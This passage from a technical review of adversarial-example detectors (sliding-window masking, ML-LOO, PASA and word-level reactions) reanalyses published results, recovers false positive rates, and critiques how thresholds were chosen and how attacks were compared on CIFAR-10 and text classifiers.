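Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, drew the same distinction for a method that alters the network instead of the image. They used dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units of a network, and compared the outputs over repeated runs. They argued that measuring disagreement between runs should help avoid false alarms. A handwritten digit that could be a 1 or a 7 gets high entropy on every run because the image is ambiguous, but the runs agree with one another. A detector based on entropy flags this harmless digit, while one based on mutual information, which measures the disagreement, should not.

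Neither term on the right of the identity can be negative, so disagreement can't exceed the entropy of the average prediction. Smith and Gal note that an attack that raises the probability of the wrong class also lowers this entropy, and therefore the maximum possible disagreement. If the classifier gives the same wrong answer with near certainty under every mask, both measures will miss the attack.

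### Scores that register a change

One simple way to measure the effect of the masks is to count the masked copies whose label differs from that of the unmasked image. Another is to compute the variance of one fixed class's probability over the mask positions. The class has to stay fixed because, if the defender used the probability of the top class at each position, the classifier that alternates between dog and cat with 100% confidence would have a variance of zero. Smith and Gal show that the variance, averaged over the classes, is proportional to the leading term in a series expansion of the mutual information, which helps explain why it has worked as a detection score.

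A third option is to measure how far each masked prediction moves from the unmasked prediction $p_0$, for instance with

$$d_i = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{k=1}^{K} |p_{ik} - p_{0k}|,$$

which runs from 0 for identical predictions to 1 for predictions with no overlap. This distance also registers a loss of confidence that leaves the label unchanged. The table applies each score to three extreme cases.

| Classifier's output | SMCE (bits) | Labels changed | Variance of P(dog) | Average $d_i$ |
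|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% dog, 50% cat, with or without a mask | 1 | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Dog without a mask; dog under half the masks, cat under the rest, always with certainty | 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Dog without a mask, cat under every mask, always with certainty | 0 | 100% | 0 | 1 |

In the last row, the predictions for the masked copies are identical, so the variance and the mutual information are both zero. Only a comparison with the prediction for the unmasked image shows the change.

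Wang, Sun and colleagues (2018) had already used label counts to detect adversarial examples. In *Detecting Adversarial Samples for Deep Neural Networks through Mutation Testing*, they made 1,000 randomly altered copies of each image and computed the share whose label changed. They list covering a rectangle as one possible alteration. On CIFAR-10, the label changed in 54% to 69% of the copies of FGSM, Carlini–Wagner and JSMA examples, compared with 24% for correctly classified clean images in one setting. For clean images that the network got wrong, the label changed in 42% to 48% of copies, so this score would also flag ordinary mistakes as attacks.

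On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, larger alterations changed more labels but made the ratio of adversarial to clean label changes much smaller. The smallest alterations changed 0.13% of clean labels and roughly 5% to 10% of adversarial ones, while the largest changed 6% of clean labels and 17% to 27% of adversarial ones. *Adversarial Sample Detection for Deep Neural Network through Model Mutation Testing* (2018) applies the same count to altered copies of the network, and again the labels of adversarial images changed more often than those of normal ones.

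Label counts can also reduce the number of model runs. Wang and colleagues use a sequential test, which updates the odds after each copy and stops once they strongly favour one side. Suppose a defender places the masks at random and wants to distinguish a change rate of 30% from one of 10%, with a 5% error rate either way. Each changed label multiplies the odds by 3 (0.3/0.1), and each unchanged label multiplies them by 0.78 (0.7/0.9). The test flags the image when the odds reach 19 and passes it when they fall to 1/19. Three changed labels at the start are enough to flag an image, and twelve unchanged ones are enough to pass it. Borderline images take longer, but many would need far fewer than 676 runs. The 5% error rate applies only to the judgement about the change rate, so an adversarial image whose label rarely changes would still pass.

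### The missing test without a mask

Li and colleagues vary the mask size and the classifier, but they don't report the entropy of the unmasked images, so readers can't tell how much of the detector's success comes from the masks.

The test would take little compute. For each clean and adversarial image, the defender computes $H(p_0)$ from a single classifier run, then compares its detection rate with that of SMCE at the same false positive rate. If the two rates match, one run detects as many adversarial images as 676 runs. If SMCE detects more, the difference is the gain from masking.

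The detector is based on the idea that masks disturb adversarial images more than clean ones. Subtracting $H(p_0)$ from SMCE would test this idea more directly. A detector can succeed even if the idea is false. In the two-class example, SMCE easily separates the clean image from the one with the evenly spread perturbation of 5, even though the mask raised the clean image's entropy slightly more.

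The published results offer some hints about how much the signal depends on masking. A 3-pixel mask hides less than 1% of a CIFAR-10 image, yet Li and colleagues' accuracy with it was within eight percentage points of their accuracy with the 7-pixel mask on every attack. This would be expected if much of the signal were there before masking. However, their illustration of 16 masked copies shows confidence falling considerably at some mask positions on an adversarial image and barely changing on the clean original. Masking clearly affected that adversarial image, but one pair of images isn't enough to show how much masks add on average.

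A score based on variation would not necessarily do better either. In *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty*, Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2024) compared measures of level and disagreement using several versions of a network instead of several masks. They found that the measures of disagreement have limitations on inputs unlike the training data. Smith and Gal hypothesize that adversarial images are such inputs. If so, the same limitations could affect the detection of adversarial images.

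## What the sliding-window detector caught, attack by attack

Li and colleagues tested SWM-AED only on CIFAR-10. They drew 1,800 random images from the test set as a clean group and made adversarial versions with nine attacks, 200 images per attack. Their results also include a tenth attack, OnePixel. For each attack, they ran the detector on a mixture of adversarial and clean images, tried several thresholds and recorded the best result.

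The paper's main results come from a 7-by-7-pixel mask and a ResNet-18 that labels 96% of clean images correctly. The paper reports accuracy, precision and the detection rate. The false positive rates in the last column follow from those three figures.

| Attack | Accuracy | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSMA | 96% | 97% | 5% |
| DeepFool | 90% | 95% | 15% |
| Pixle | 89% | 96% | 18% |
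| FGSM | 85.5% | 93% | 22% |
| FFGSM | 82% | 86% | 22% |
| PIFGSM++ | 79% | 83% | 25% |
| PGD | 76% | 75% | 23% |
| APGD | 75% | 82% | 32% |
| OnePixel | 73.5% | 77% | 30% |
| BIM | 62.5% | 81% | 56% |
| Mean | 80.9% | 86.5% | 24.8% |

The order mostly fits the small-margin explanation. JSMA and DeepFool stop soon after the label changes, and the detector does best on them. PGD, APGD and BIM keep raising the loss after that, and all three are near the bottom. The single-step attacks, FGSM and FFGSM, fall in between.

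The size of the perturbation doesn't explain the order. Xu and Li, who also worked on SWM-AED, and their colleagues measured several of the same attacks on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 that also had 96% accuracy (*A Spatially Distributed Perturbation Strategy with Smoothed Gradient Sign Method*, 2026). PGD moved images by an average Euclidean distance of 1.280, about six times DeepFool's 0.205. If the perturbations in the detector experiments were about these sizes, SWM-AED is better at catching DeepFool than PGD, even though DeepFool changes images less.

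The OnePixel result is harder to interpret, partly because Li and colleagues don't specify whether they left out failed attacks. Su and colleagues' single-pixel attack failed on most CIFAR-10 test images, while FGSM succeeded on 82.6% of images in Xu and colleagues' tests. If the adversarial group includes failed attacks, the classifier still labeled some of its images correctly, and the detection rate partly measures how well SWM-AED spots harmless alterations.

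### Recovering the false positive rates

For PGD, the detection rate is 75% and the precision is 76.53%. If there were 100 adversarial images, the detector flagged 75 of them. Those 75 make up 76.53% of all flagged images, so it flagged 98 in total, including 23 clean ones. An accuracy of 76% on 200 images means it made 152 correct decisions, catching 75 adversarial images and letting 77 clean ones through. Adding the 23 false alarms to the 77 gives 100 clean images.

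All 60 rows in the paper's six results tables fit 100 adversarial and 100 clean images in this way. The tables therefore seem to use only half of the 200 adversarial images per attack that the text describes. Because the two groups are the same size, accuracy equals balanced accuracy, and

$$\text{false positive rate} = 1 + \text{detection rate} - 2 \times \text{accuracy}.$$

The rates are imprecise because each row has only 100 clean images. The 95% confidence interval is about 2% to 11% for JSMA's 5% rate and about 16% to 32% for PGD's 23% rate. The standard error for accuracy is about 3 percentage points in each row.

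### When attacks are rare

Half the images in these tests were adversarial. If only one input in 1,000 were a PGD attack, precision would fall from 76.53% to about 0.3%. Among 100,000 inputs, the detector would catch 75 of the 100 attacks but also flag 22,977 clean images, so a person checking the flagged images would review about 300 for each real attack.

For half the warnings to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.075%, even if the detector still caught 75% of attacks. An experiment with 100 clean images can't measure a rate that low, because even if the detector flagged none of them, the true rate could still be as high as 3%.

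### A different threshold for each attack

Li and colleagues recorded the best result separately for each attack, but a defender doesn't know which attack is coming and has to choose one threshold. The false positive rates suggest that the recorded thresholds differ a lot. If the clean images come from the same population, a single threshold should give about the same rate in all ten rows. The rates range from 5% for JSMA to 56% for BIM, which is much more variation than sampling error would explain.

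The recorded results limit how well a stricter threshold could do. For PGD, the detection rate is 52 points above the false positive rate. With equal numbers of clean and adversarial images, accuracy rises and falls with this gap. So if Li and colleagues chose the most accurate threshold, no other threshold they tried had a wider gap on the same images. In that case, at a false positive rate of 5%, the detector could catch at most 57% of PGD examples and, because the gap for BIM is 25 points, at most 30% of BIM examples. The actual detection rates could be much lower.

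At the default threshold of 0.1 bits, Li and colleagues also report accuracy above 90% for JSMA and DeepFool and above 60% for BIM. With equal numbers of clean and adversarial images, accuracy above 90% requires a false positive rate below 20%, even if the detector catches every attack. If the false positive rate was similar in the BIM test, the 25-point gap means that the default threshold caught less than 45% of BIM examples. The 81% in the table seems to require a threshold that flags more than half of all clean images.

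Choosing the threshold on the test images also inflates the measured accuracy. An uninformative score averages 50% accuracy at any threshold fixed in advance. If the tester instead picks the best of all possible thresholds after seeing the scores of 100 adversarial and 100 clean images, the average rises to about 54%. The inflation is smaller if the tester tries only a few thresholds. It can't explain the 96% on JSMA, or even the 62.5% on BIM, but it matters for the results near 50% that are discussed below.

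Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, avoided this problem when they tested a detector that uses a second network to check the classifier's answers. They reserved 15% of the training images for setting thresholds and chose values that flagged 5% of the clean images in that set. On the CIFAR-10 test images, the false positive rate was 5.55%, averaged over three training runs. Each evaluation used 1,000 attacks, all of which had changed a correct label, and they reported detection rates at false positive rates of 1% and 5%.

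Vashagh and Razavi-Far's detector caught 39% of PGD examples on CIFAR-10 at a false positive rate of 5%. This isn't directly comparable with SWM-AED's 75%, because they designed their attacks to fool the detector as well as the classifier, while Li and colleagues attacked only the classifier.

### Does the mask size matter?

Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with smaller and larger masks on the same 96%-accurate ResNet-18. These are the averages over the ten attacks, again with the best threshold for each.

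| Mask | Share of image hidden | Accuracy | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 0.9% | 78.8% | 81.7% | 24.1% |
| 7 × 7 | 4.8% | 80.9% | 86.5% | 24.8% |
| 9 × 9 | 7.9% | 78.6% | 87.5% | 30.4% |

The average detection rates differ by only about two points across mask sizes, although the largest mask hides nine times as many pixels as the smallest. Li and colleagues consider 7 by 7 the best size for most attacks. They argue that a smaller mask may not cover enough of the image's local features, while a larger one adds noise. The false positive rates fit the claim about noise, since going from 7 by 7 to 9 by 9 raises the average false positive rate by almost six points and the average detection rate by only one.

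The 7-by-7 mask beat the 9-by-9 mask on all ten attacks, by 1 to 3.5 points. Each difference is within the sampling error, but the consistent direction suggests a small real advantage. If the ten tests shared clean images, this evidence is weaker than ten independent wins, because the same few images could have favoured one mask every time.

The 7-by-7 mask did better than the 3-by-3 mask on six attacks and slightly worse on four. The largest gains were on APGD (67% to 75%), PIFGSM++ (73% to 79%) and PGD (71% to 76%). The smaller mask did better by 0.5 to 1.5 points on JSMA, DeepFool, Pixle and OnePixel. A larger mask may help against attacks that push an image well inside the wrong class, because it disturbs the image more. But even the 8-point gain on APGD may be due to chance, since it is the largest of ten differences and is less than two standard errors if the two tests used different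 images.

Li and colleagues conclude that defenders should adjust the mask size to the attack. To do that, a defender would have to know the attack first, which is also the problem with adjusting the threshold.

### Less accurate classifiers

The 96%-accurate ResNet-18 is the paper's most favourable case. Li and colleagues also used the 7-by-7 mask with three classifiers that were around 80% accurate: another ResNet-18, the deeper ResNet-50, and VGG-11, an older type of convolutional network with 11 layers. The table shows the detector's accuracy on four of the attacks and its average over all ten.

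| Classifier | Classifier's accuracy | JSMA | PGD | BIM | OnePixel | Mean of ten attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 96% | 96% | 76% | 62.5% | 73.5% | 80.9% |
| ResNet-18 | 80.8% | 78% | 62% | 52% | 55% | 65.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 79.1% | 82% | 73% | 51.5% | 51% | 69.9% |
| VGG-11 | 81.3% | 81.5% | 77% | 55.5% | 56% | 72.7% |

The weaker of the two ResNet-18 classifiers is 15 points less accurate than the stronger one, and its detector is 16 points less accurate. Most of the detector's drop comes from clean images, where the average false positive rate rises from about 25% to 49%. The average detection rate falls from 86.5% to 79%. Li and colleagues expect this because a weaker classifier is less sure of clean images. But they trained only one network at each accuracy level, so the comparison can't show whether the weaker one is less confident because of its lower accuracy or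 because of how they trained it.

On BIM and OnePixel, the detector's results with the weaker classifiers are close to chance. All six figures in the table are between 51% and 56%, and a useless score would average about 54% with the best possible threshold. With ResNet-50, the detector at its best threshold flagged 94% of BIM examples, but also 91% of clean images. For OnePixel, its best threshold flagged 11% of adversarial images and 9% of clean ones.

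Li and colleagues conclude that a deeper network significantly improves detection, because ResNet-50 did better on average than the equally weak ResNet-18. But VGG-11, which has the fewest layers of the three, had the highest average, and ResNet-50 did worse than ResNet-18 on Pixle (67.5% against 75.5%). With only one network of each kind, differences in design or training could explain the results as well as depth could.

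In the VGG-11 results, PGD and FGSM have identical precision, recall, F1 score (which combines precision and recall) and accuracy. This could be chance, but it could also be a copying mistake.

Across all six tables, 51 of the 60 results are above 62%, consistent with the abstract's "over 62% in most cases". Eight of the other nine are for BIM or OnePixel with the weaker classifiers, or for BIM with the 3-by-3 or 9-by-9 mask. The ninth is for PGD with the weaker ResNet-18, at exactly 62%.

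### BIM and PGD should score alike

The 13.5-point difference between BIM and PGD is hard to explain, because the two attacks work almost identically. In torchattacks, a common library of attack code, both take ten steps of 2/255 within a limit of 8/255 by default. PGD differs only in starting from a random point inside the limit. Ten steps can change a pixel value by up to 20/255, which is enough to cross the full allowed range of 16/255, so the starting point shouldn't matter much.

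Sampling error is unlikely to explain the difference, which is about three standard errors in the main results. PGD also scored higher in every other test, by 10.5 points with the 3-by-3 mask, 14 points with the 9-by-9 mask, and between 10 and 21.5 points with the weaker classifiers.

The most likely cause is that Li and colleagues ran the two attacks with different settings. Their paper doesn't give the size limit, step size or number of steps for any attack, so a reader would have to look for them in the released code. Without them, we can't tell which attack had the stronger settings. If BIM had the larger limit or more steps, it may have pushed images so far into the wrong class that the classifier became as confident as it is on clean images. If BIM was much weaker, many of its attacks may have failed, leaving images that the classifier still labelled correctly and confidently. Either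 way, BIM examples would look like clean images to the detector. Attack success rates would help distinguish the two cases, but Li and colleagues don't report them.

This also limits what the other rows show. A detection rate for "PGD" applies to PGD at one strength, and the same algorithm could be easier or harder to detect with other settings. Xu and colleagues do give their settings for PGD, which took ten steps of 4/255 within a limit of 8/255 and fooled the classifier on all 1,000 images. Running SWM-AED on images made this way, and then varying the limit, would show how much its results depend on the attack's strength.

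### The comparison with adversarial training

Li and colleagues compare SWM-AED with adversarial training and two faster variants of it, using PGD attacks on ResNet-18. They report success rates of about 47% for the retrained networks and 76% for SWM-AED, and conclude that the detector is the better defence.

The two percentages measure different things. The 47% is the rate of resistance to the attack, which for a retrained classifier normally means the share of attacked images it still labels correctly. The 76% is the detector's accuracy on a mix of attacked and clean images, where chance is 50%. If the two are compared directly, even a detector that let every image through would beat adversarial training, 50% to 47%.

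A fairer comparison is to count the right and wrong labels each defense gives on 100 PGD examples. On the usual reading of the 47%, an adversarially trained network labels 47 correctly and 53 incorrectly. SWM-AED rejects 75 and lets 25 through. If every attack succeeded, those 25 all get wrong labels, and none of the 100 gets a right one. The detector therefore allows fewer than half as many wrong labels, but it doesn't help a system that must label every image.

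The detector also rejects 23 of every 100 clean images. Adversarial training often lowers accuracy on clean images, but Li and colleagues don't report the retrained networks' clean accuracy, so a reader can't compare how much the two methods hurt performance on clean images.

The attacks may also have differed in difficulty. Researchers normally test an adversarially trained network by running PGD against that network, so the attack adapts to the defence. If Li and colleagues did this for the retrained networks, SWM-AED had the easier test, because the attack on it targeted only the classifier and not the detector.

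Li and colleagues also present SWM-AED as a way to avoid catastrophic overfitting, a failure of some adversarial training in which a network suddenly loses its resistance to multi-step attacks while still resisting single-step ones. SWM-AED can't fail in that way because it doesn't retrain the classifier. But its threshold can still overfit the test images, and the way they recorded their results doesn't guard against this.

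### Rivals, priority and follow-up

Li and colleagues compare SWM-AED with only one other defence, adversarial training. Their survey of earlier work lists many detectors they could have tested on the same images. One from 2024 compares an image's entropy before and after reducing its bit depth, which limits how many values each colour can take. That detector would have been a good comparison because it also relies on entropy but doesn't require hundreds of masked copies. Without such a test, the results don't show whether SWM-AED catches more than a detector that needs less computation.

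The experiments also don't include larger images, a dataset with more classes, or an adaptive attack. Li and colleagues describe the detector as suitable for widespread deployment, but all their evidence comes from 32-pixel images in ten classes. A mask of a given size would cover a different fraction of an object in larger images, and more classes might require a different threshold.

Li and colleagues also say they are the first to show that adversarial examples are more sensitive to occlusion than clean images. Yang and colleagues had already used the effect of hiding single pixels for detection in 2019, and Zuo and Zeng had used random erasure in 2020. Attack as Defense, the detector that Morimoto and colleagues combined with their correction method, also relies on the fragility of adversarial images. The new part of SWM-AED is its score, SMCE.

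There seems to be no independent replication yet. The February 2026 article by Xu and colleagues uses masks to build a stronger attack rather than detect one. It blacks out non-overlapping squares of the image one at a time to find where this most lowers the classifier's confidence in the true class. The attack then allows larger changes in that region than elsewhere. It also replaces FGSM's all-or-nothing steps with a smooth function, so pixel values with small gradients change less.

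With ten steps, this attack fooled the 96%-accurate ResNet-18 on 99.4% of images. Its perturbations had an average Euclidean size of 0.729, about 43% less than PGD's. The attack would be an interesting test for SWM-AED because it concentrates the perturbation in the region where a mask has the most effect on a clean image. A mask over that region would remove much of the perturbation, but also much of the evidence for the true class. Xu and colleagues don't test the attack against SWM-AED or any other detector.

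## Hiding one feature at a time and measuring the spread

ML-LOO (multi-layer leave-one-out), a detector that Yang and colleagues introduced in 2019, hides one pixel value at a time instead of a square and measures how much the effect varies across pixel values. Its score depends on differences in output, so it avoids one weakness of SMCE. If the classifier has low confidence in its label for an image but no mask changes its output, every difference is zero and the image passes.

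Let $f(x)_c$ be the probability of class $c$, where $c$ is the classifier's top class for the unmasked image $x$. Let $x_{(i)}$ be the same image with feature $i$ set to zero. The leave-one-out attribution of feature $i$ is

$$\phi(x)_i = f(x)_c - f(x_{(i)})_c.$$

In the formula, a feature is one colour value of one pixel, so a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 of them. A feature's score is positive if hiding it lowers the classifier's confidence and negative if hiding it raises confidence. The scores form a map with the same shape as the image. This map is similar to the occlusion maps of Zeiler and Fergus, but it is finer and uses the predicted class instead of the correct one.

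Yang and colleagues drew these maps for CIFAR-10 images before and after a Carlini–Wagner attack. The two versions of each image looked the same, but their maps were very different, and the adversarial version's scores were more widely spread. Most adversarial images also had a wider spread than an arbitrary clean image. Detection depends on this second result because the original image isn't available for comparison.

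### The interquartile range

Yang and colleagues measure the spread with the interquartile range (IQR), which is the value three quarters of the way up the sorted scores minus the value a quarter of the way up. Under their definition, the IQR of eight scores is the sixth smallest minus the second smallest. The scores below are invented and in percentage points of confidence.

| Image | Scores in order | Quartiles | IQR |
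|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | −0.2, −0.1, 0, 0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 2 | −0.1 and 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Adversarial | −3, −2, −0.5, 0.5, 1, 2.5, 3, 4 | −2 and 2.5 | 4.5 |

A detector with a threshold of, say, 1 point would flag the second image and pass the first.

The IQR ignores extreme scores. If the largest score on the clean image were 20 instead of 2, the IQR would still be 0.2, but the standard deviation would rise from 0.7 to 6.6, far above the adversarial image's 2.3. Using the IQR therefore makes a clean image in which one feature matters a lot less likely to be mistaken for an adversarial one. In an appendix to the 2019 version, Yang and colleagues compared the IQR with the standard deviation and the median absolute deviation. The IQR had the highest AUC on all three attacks they tried.

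The same property could hide a very local attack. OnePixel in its basic form changes three of the 3,072 values, and the scores for those three values barely affect the quartiles, however large they are. The detector can then succeed only if the attack also widens the spread of the other scores, for instance by leaving a small margin.

### Why a confident wrong answer hides the spread

In the two-class linear classifier used earlier, every leave-one-out score contains the factor $p(1-p)$, the slope of the softmax curve, and so does the IQR. If the features' effects on the margin vary equally in every image, an adversarial image with a margin of 1 has about eleven times the IQR of a clean image with a margin of 4, but an adversarial image with a margin of 8 has only about a fiftieth of the clean image's IQR and passes easily.

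An attacker can remove this clue by matching the confidence of ordinary images. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the IQR of the output scores fails when adversarial examples vary in confidence. They don't compare the IQR with confidence alone on low-margin attacks, so it is unclear, as with SWM-AED, how much the 3,072 masks add there.

Their remedy is to look inside the network. They reason that a small perturbation doesn't turn a cat into a confident dog in one step. The network's internal representation drifts away from that of the original layer by layer, so neurons in the middle layers may still be unstable when the output is not. If $f_n(x)$ is the value of hidden neuron $n$, its attributions are

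$$\phi_{f_n}(x)_i = f_n(x) - f_n(x_{(i)}).$$

The detector computes the IQR of these scores for each chosen neuron. Neurons work on different scales, so the IQRs can't simply be added up. A logistic regression learns a weight $w_n$ for each one and a constant $b$, and estimates the probability that the image is adversarial:

$$P(\text{adversarial}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(b+\sum_n w_n \mathrm{IQR}_n)}}.$$

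Learning the weights requires both adversarial and unaltered images. For each attack, Yang and colleagues trained the detector on 1,000 adversarial images and their originals, then tested it on another 1,000 pairs. A defender therefore has to choose an attack to train on, which SWM-AED doesn't require. The defender also needs access to the classifier's hidden layers.

Using the hidden layers adds no classifier runs, because each run computes their values anyway, but the masking requires many. By the formula, a CIFAR-10 image needs 3,073 runs, one for each of its 3,072 values and one for the unmasked image. That is about four and a half times the 676 runs SWM-AED needs with a 7-pixel mask and a stride of 1. A 224-by-224-pixel colour photograph would need 150,529. Hiding all three colours of a pixel together would cut the CIFAR-10 total to 1,025. Yang and colleagues name the method's inefficiency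 as a limitation and suggest hiding only a random sample of pixels.

### Results when the attack is known

ML-LOO's AUC was between 0.981 and 0.999 on all six attacks with a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, when the training and test examples came from the same attack. At a false positive rate of 1%, it detected 82% to 96% of the examples from five of the attacks, but only 46% of those from JSMA. JSMA changes few pixels and the IQR is insensitive to a few extreme scores, which may explain the low figure, but the experiment doesn't isolate that cause.

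The results also depend on the network. With DenseNet, a 121-layer network, ML-LOO still caught 99% of PGD and FGSM examples at a false positive rate of 1%, but only 33% of Carlini–Wagner, 24% of DeepFool and 12% of JSMA examples. All the AUCs were at least 0.964, so AUC is a poor guide to how many attacks the detector would miss at a strict threshold.

Yang and colleagues used only images that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack, so the false positive rates exclude clean images that it misclassifies. The detector would probably flag those more often, since ordinary mistakes also tend to be unstable under small changes. The results for DenseNet on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, also appear to contain a copying error, because all 48 figures for Carlini–Wagner, PGD and FGSM reappear unchanged for JSMA, DeepFool and the Boundary Attack.

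### Attacks of mixed confidence

To test the hidden layers, Yang and colleagues generated Carlini–Wagner examples with the confidence setting $\kappa$ drawn at random from the odd numbers between 1 and 29. They chose this range so that the model would be about as confident on the adversarial images as on the originals. They trained the detector on these mixed examples and tested it on new mixed examples, low-confidence examples ($\kappa = 0$) and high-confidence examples ($\kappa = 50$). A parallel experiment used PGD with perturbation limits from 1/255 to 8/255 in training, 0.005 (about 1.3/255) for the low-confidence examples and 0.03 (about 7.7/255) for the high-confidence ones.

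| Test examples | Carlini–Wagner AUC | Caught at 5% false positives | PGD AUC | Caught at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | 0.711 | 21% | 0.767 | 23% |
| Mixed | 0.840 | 42% | 0.953 | 77% |
| High confidence | 0.988 | 94% | 0.996 | 98% |

The mixed row is the best evidence that ML-LOO detects more than just a small margin. Confidence alone should be nearly useless on these Carlini–Wagner examples, yet ML-LOO reached an AUC of 0.840. Three detectors that use hidden layers without masking pixels reached at most 0.65 on the same images. ML-LOO still missed more than half of the mixed examples at a false positive rate of 5%.

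The low-confidence row is surprising because these attacks are usually the easiest for masking detectors to catch. When Yang and colleagues trained ML-LOO on ordinary Carlini–Wagner examples, its AUC was 0.995. They don't give $\kappa$ for that test, but one rival detector had identical scores on it and on the low-confidence examples, which suggests that the two test sets were the same. If so, changing only the training examples lowered the AUC from 0.995 to 0.711.

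A likely reason is that the logistic regression gives each neuron a single weight. At the output, a wide spread suggests an attack when confidence is low, but a very narrow spread suggests one when confidence is high. One weight can't fit both patterns, so a detector trained on mixed examples may learn to ignore the output, including the wide spread that helps identify low-confidence attacks. A classifier that can learn thresholds in both directions, such as a decision tree, might avoid this, but Yang and colleagues don't test one.

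### Attacks the detector has not seen

Yang and colleagues also trained ML-LOO on Carlini–Wagner examples and tested it on the other five attacks, again with the CIFAR-10 ResNet. The detection rates below are at a false positive rate of 5%.

| Attack in the test | AUC, trained on the same attack | Caught | AUC, trained on Carlini–Wagner | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 0.997 | 99% | 0.994 | 97% |
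| DeepFool | 0.994 | 96% | 0.992 | 96% |
| JSMA | 0.981 | 82% | 0.984 | 91% |
| PGD | 0.999 | 98% | 0.879 | 48% |
| FGSM | 0.997 | 99% | 0.796 | 14% |

They conclude that the detector can catch attacks it has never seen. This holds for the first three attacks, which, like Carlini–Wagner, tend to stop soon after the label changes. The Boundary Attack needs no gradients, so where an attack stops seems to matter more than how it works. But the detection rate for FGSM fell from 99% to 14%. Training on several attacks might help, although the mixed-confidence results show that a broader training set can also weaken detection of some examples.

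### PASA: noise instead of masks

Bhusal, Clifford and colleagues (2024), in *PASA*, keep the attribution map but replace the thousands of masks with one dose of random noise. Their detector, whose name stands for Prediction and Attribution Sensitivity Analysis, compares an image $x$ with a noisy copy $x'$ in two ways:

$$\delta_1 = \|Z(x') - Z(x)\|_1, \qquad \delta_2 = \|IG(x') - IG(x)\|_1.$$

$Z$ is the list of logits, and $\|\cdot\|_1$ adds up the absolute differences. $IG$ is the attribution map from Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a straight path from a baseline, such as a black image, to the actual image. The first number measures how far the prediction moves, and the second measures how far its explanation moves.

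Adversarial images moved more than clean ones on MNIST but less on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, so on those three the detector has to flag images that react too little. Bhusal and colleagues suggest that strongly perturbed images lie far from the decision boundary, where noise has little effect. The strength of the noise probably matters too. On CIFAR-10 its standard deviation is 15% of the range of the image's values. If that range is 0 to 1, the noise has a Euclidean length of about 8, close to the length of 10 at which Morimoto and colleagues' noisy copies mostly failed to recover the original labels.

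Bhusal and colleagues call the detector unsupervised because its thresholds come from clean images alone. But they chose the noise strength based on its performance on a set that included adversarial images, so some knowledge of attacks went into the design.

The paper also gives two conflicting rules for combining the measurements. In one passage the detector flags an image if either measurement fails its threshold, and in another it does so only if both fail. If each measurement alone has a false positive rate of 5%, the first rule gives a combined rate between 5% and 10%, and the second gives a rate between 0% and 5%.

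PASA did best against large perturbations. These are the results for a CIFAR-10 ResNet, with thresholds set for a false positive rate of 5%.

| Attack | AUC, limit 8/255 | Caught | AUC, limit 64/255 | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.87 | 23% | 0.98 | 100% |
| PGD | 0.83 | 25% | 0.98 | 100% |
| BIM | 0.75 | 11% | 0.97 | 94% |

A limit of 64/255 lets every value move by a quarter of its range, which a person would easily notice. PASA's average AUC on this network was 0.93 over 14 tests, but 11 of the 14 used limits above 8/255. The average was 0.80 on VGG-16, another CIFAR-10 network. PASA's AUC on the ResNet was only 0.59 against a version of PGD that limits the Euclidean distance, with an average change of 0.25. Bhusal and colleagues explain that Integrated Gradients may not register such subtle changes.

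BIM and PGD again gave very different results. On ImageNet with a ResNet and a limit of 8/255, the AUC was 0.97 for PGD and 0.37 for BIM, which is worse than guessing. PGD took 40 steps and BIM took 10, so the detector may be reacting to how far each attack had progressed.

PASA took an average of 0.016 seconds per image, versus 0.054 seconds for a simplified ML-LOO that Bhusal and colleagues built for comparison. Oddly, the simplified version was slower, although by their description it needs one attribution map and PASA needs two. It uses only the output layer, replaces leave-one-out with Integrated Gradients and isn't trained on adversarial examples. Its average AUC on CIFAR-10 was 0.61 with the ResNet and 0.51 with VGG-16. These figures suggest that an IQR threshold is weak without the hidden layers, but they don't test ML-LOO itself. Yang and colleagues had already found, in their appendix,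 that Integrated Gradients was less effective than leave-one-out for this purpose.

A more recent attribution-based detector also catches stronger attacks better than weaker ones. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports AUCs of 0.982 against PGD and 0.880 against FGSM for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The AUC was 0.888 against Square, which doesn't use gradients.

### Hiding one word at a time

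Leave-one-out takes much less computation on text, because a film review may have 200 words while a small photograph has 3,072 values. Hiding one altered word is also likely to remove more of the attack than hiding one altered image value, often a third or a half of the perturbation, because attacks on text classifiers often replace two or three words with near-synonyms.

Mosca, Rando-Ramirez and colleagues (2022), in *That Is a Suspicious Reaction!*, replace each word in turn with a marker for an unknown word and record how far the original label still leads. If $\hat{y}$ is the predicted label of the full text and $z_k^{(i)}$ is the logit of class $k$ with word $i$ hidden, the word-level differential reaction (WDR) of that word is

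$$\mathrm{WDR}_i = z_{\hat{y}}^{(i)} - \max_{k \neq \hat{y}} z_k^{(i)}.$$

A negative value means that hiding the word changes the label. Using logits avoids the factor $p(1-p)$ that shrinks differences in probability when the classifier is confident.

In their example, a negative film review calls the film "the worst trash" and "a sick joke". The attack changes "worst" to "tough" and "sick" to "silly", and the classifier then labels the review positive.

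| Hidden word | WDR, original review | WDR, altered review |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.89 | 4.02 |
| "worst" / "tough" | 3.43 | −3.64 |
| "sick" / "silly" | 6.76 | −2.75 |
| "absolutely" | 6.86 | 0.79 |
| "realized" | 6.89 | 2.43 |

Hiding either replacement restores the negative label, while hiding "worst" in the original only halves the lead. The classifier's lead of 4.02 on the altered review corresponds to 98% confidence between two classes, so masking revealed something that the unmasked output would not have, at least in this example. An attack that replaces as few words as possible needs all its replacements, which would explain why hiding one is often enough to restore the original label.

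An IQR would miss this pattern, because only two or three values in the list are extreme. Mosca and colleagues instead sort all the values and give the list to XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees. They trained it on 3,000 texts, half of them adversarial. In an analysis of the trained detector, the first three values in the sorted list had the most influence.

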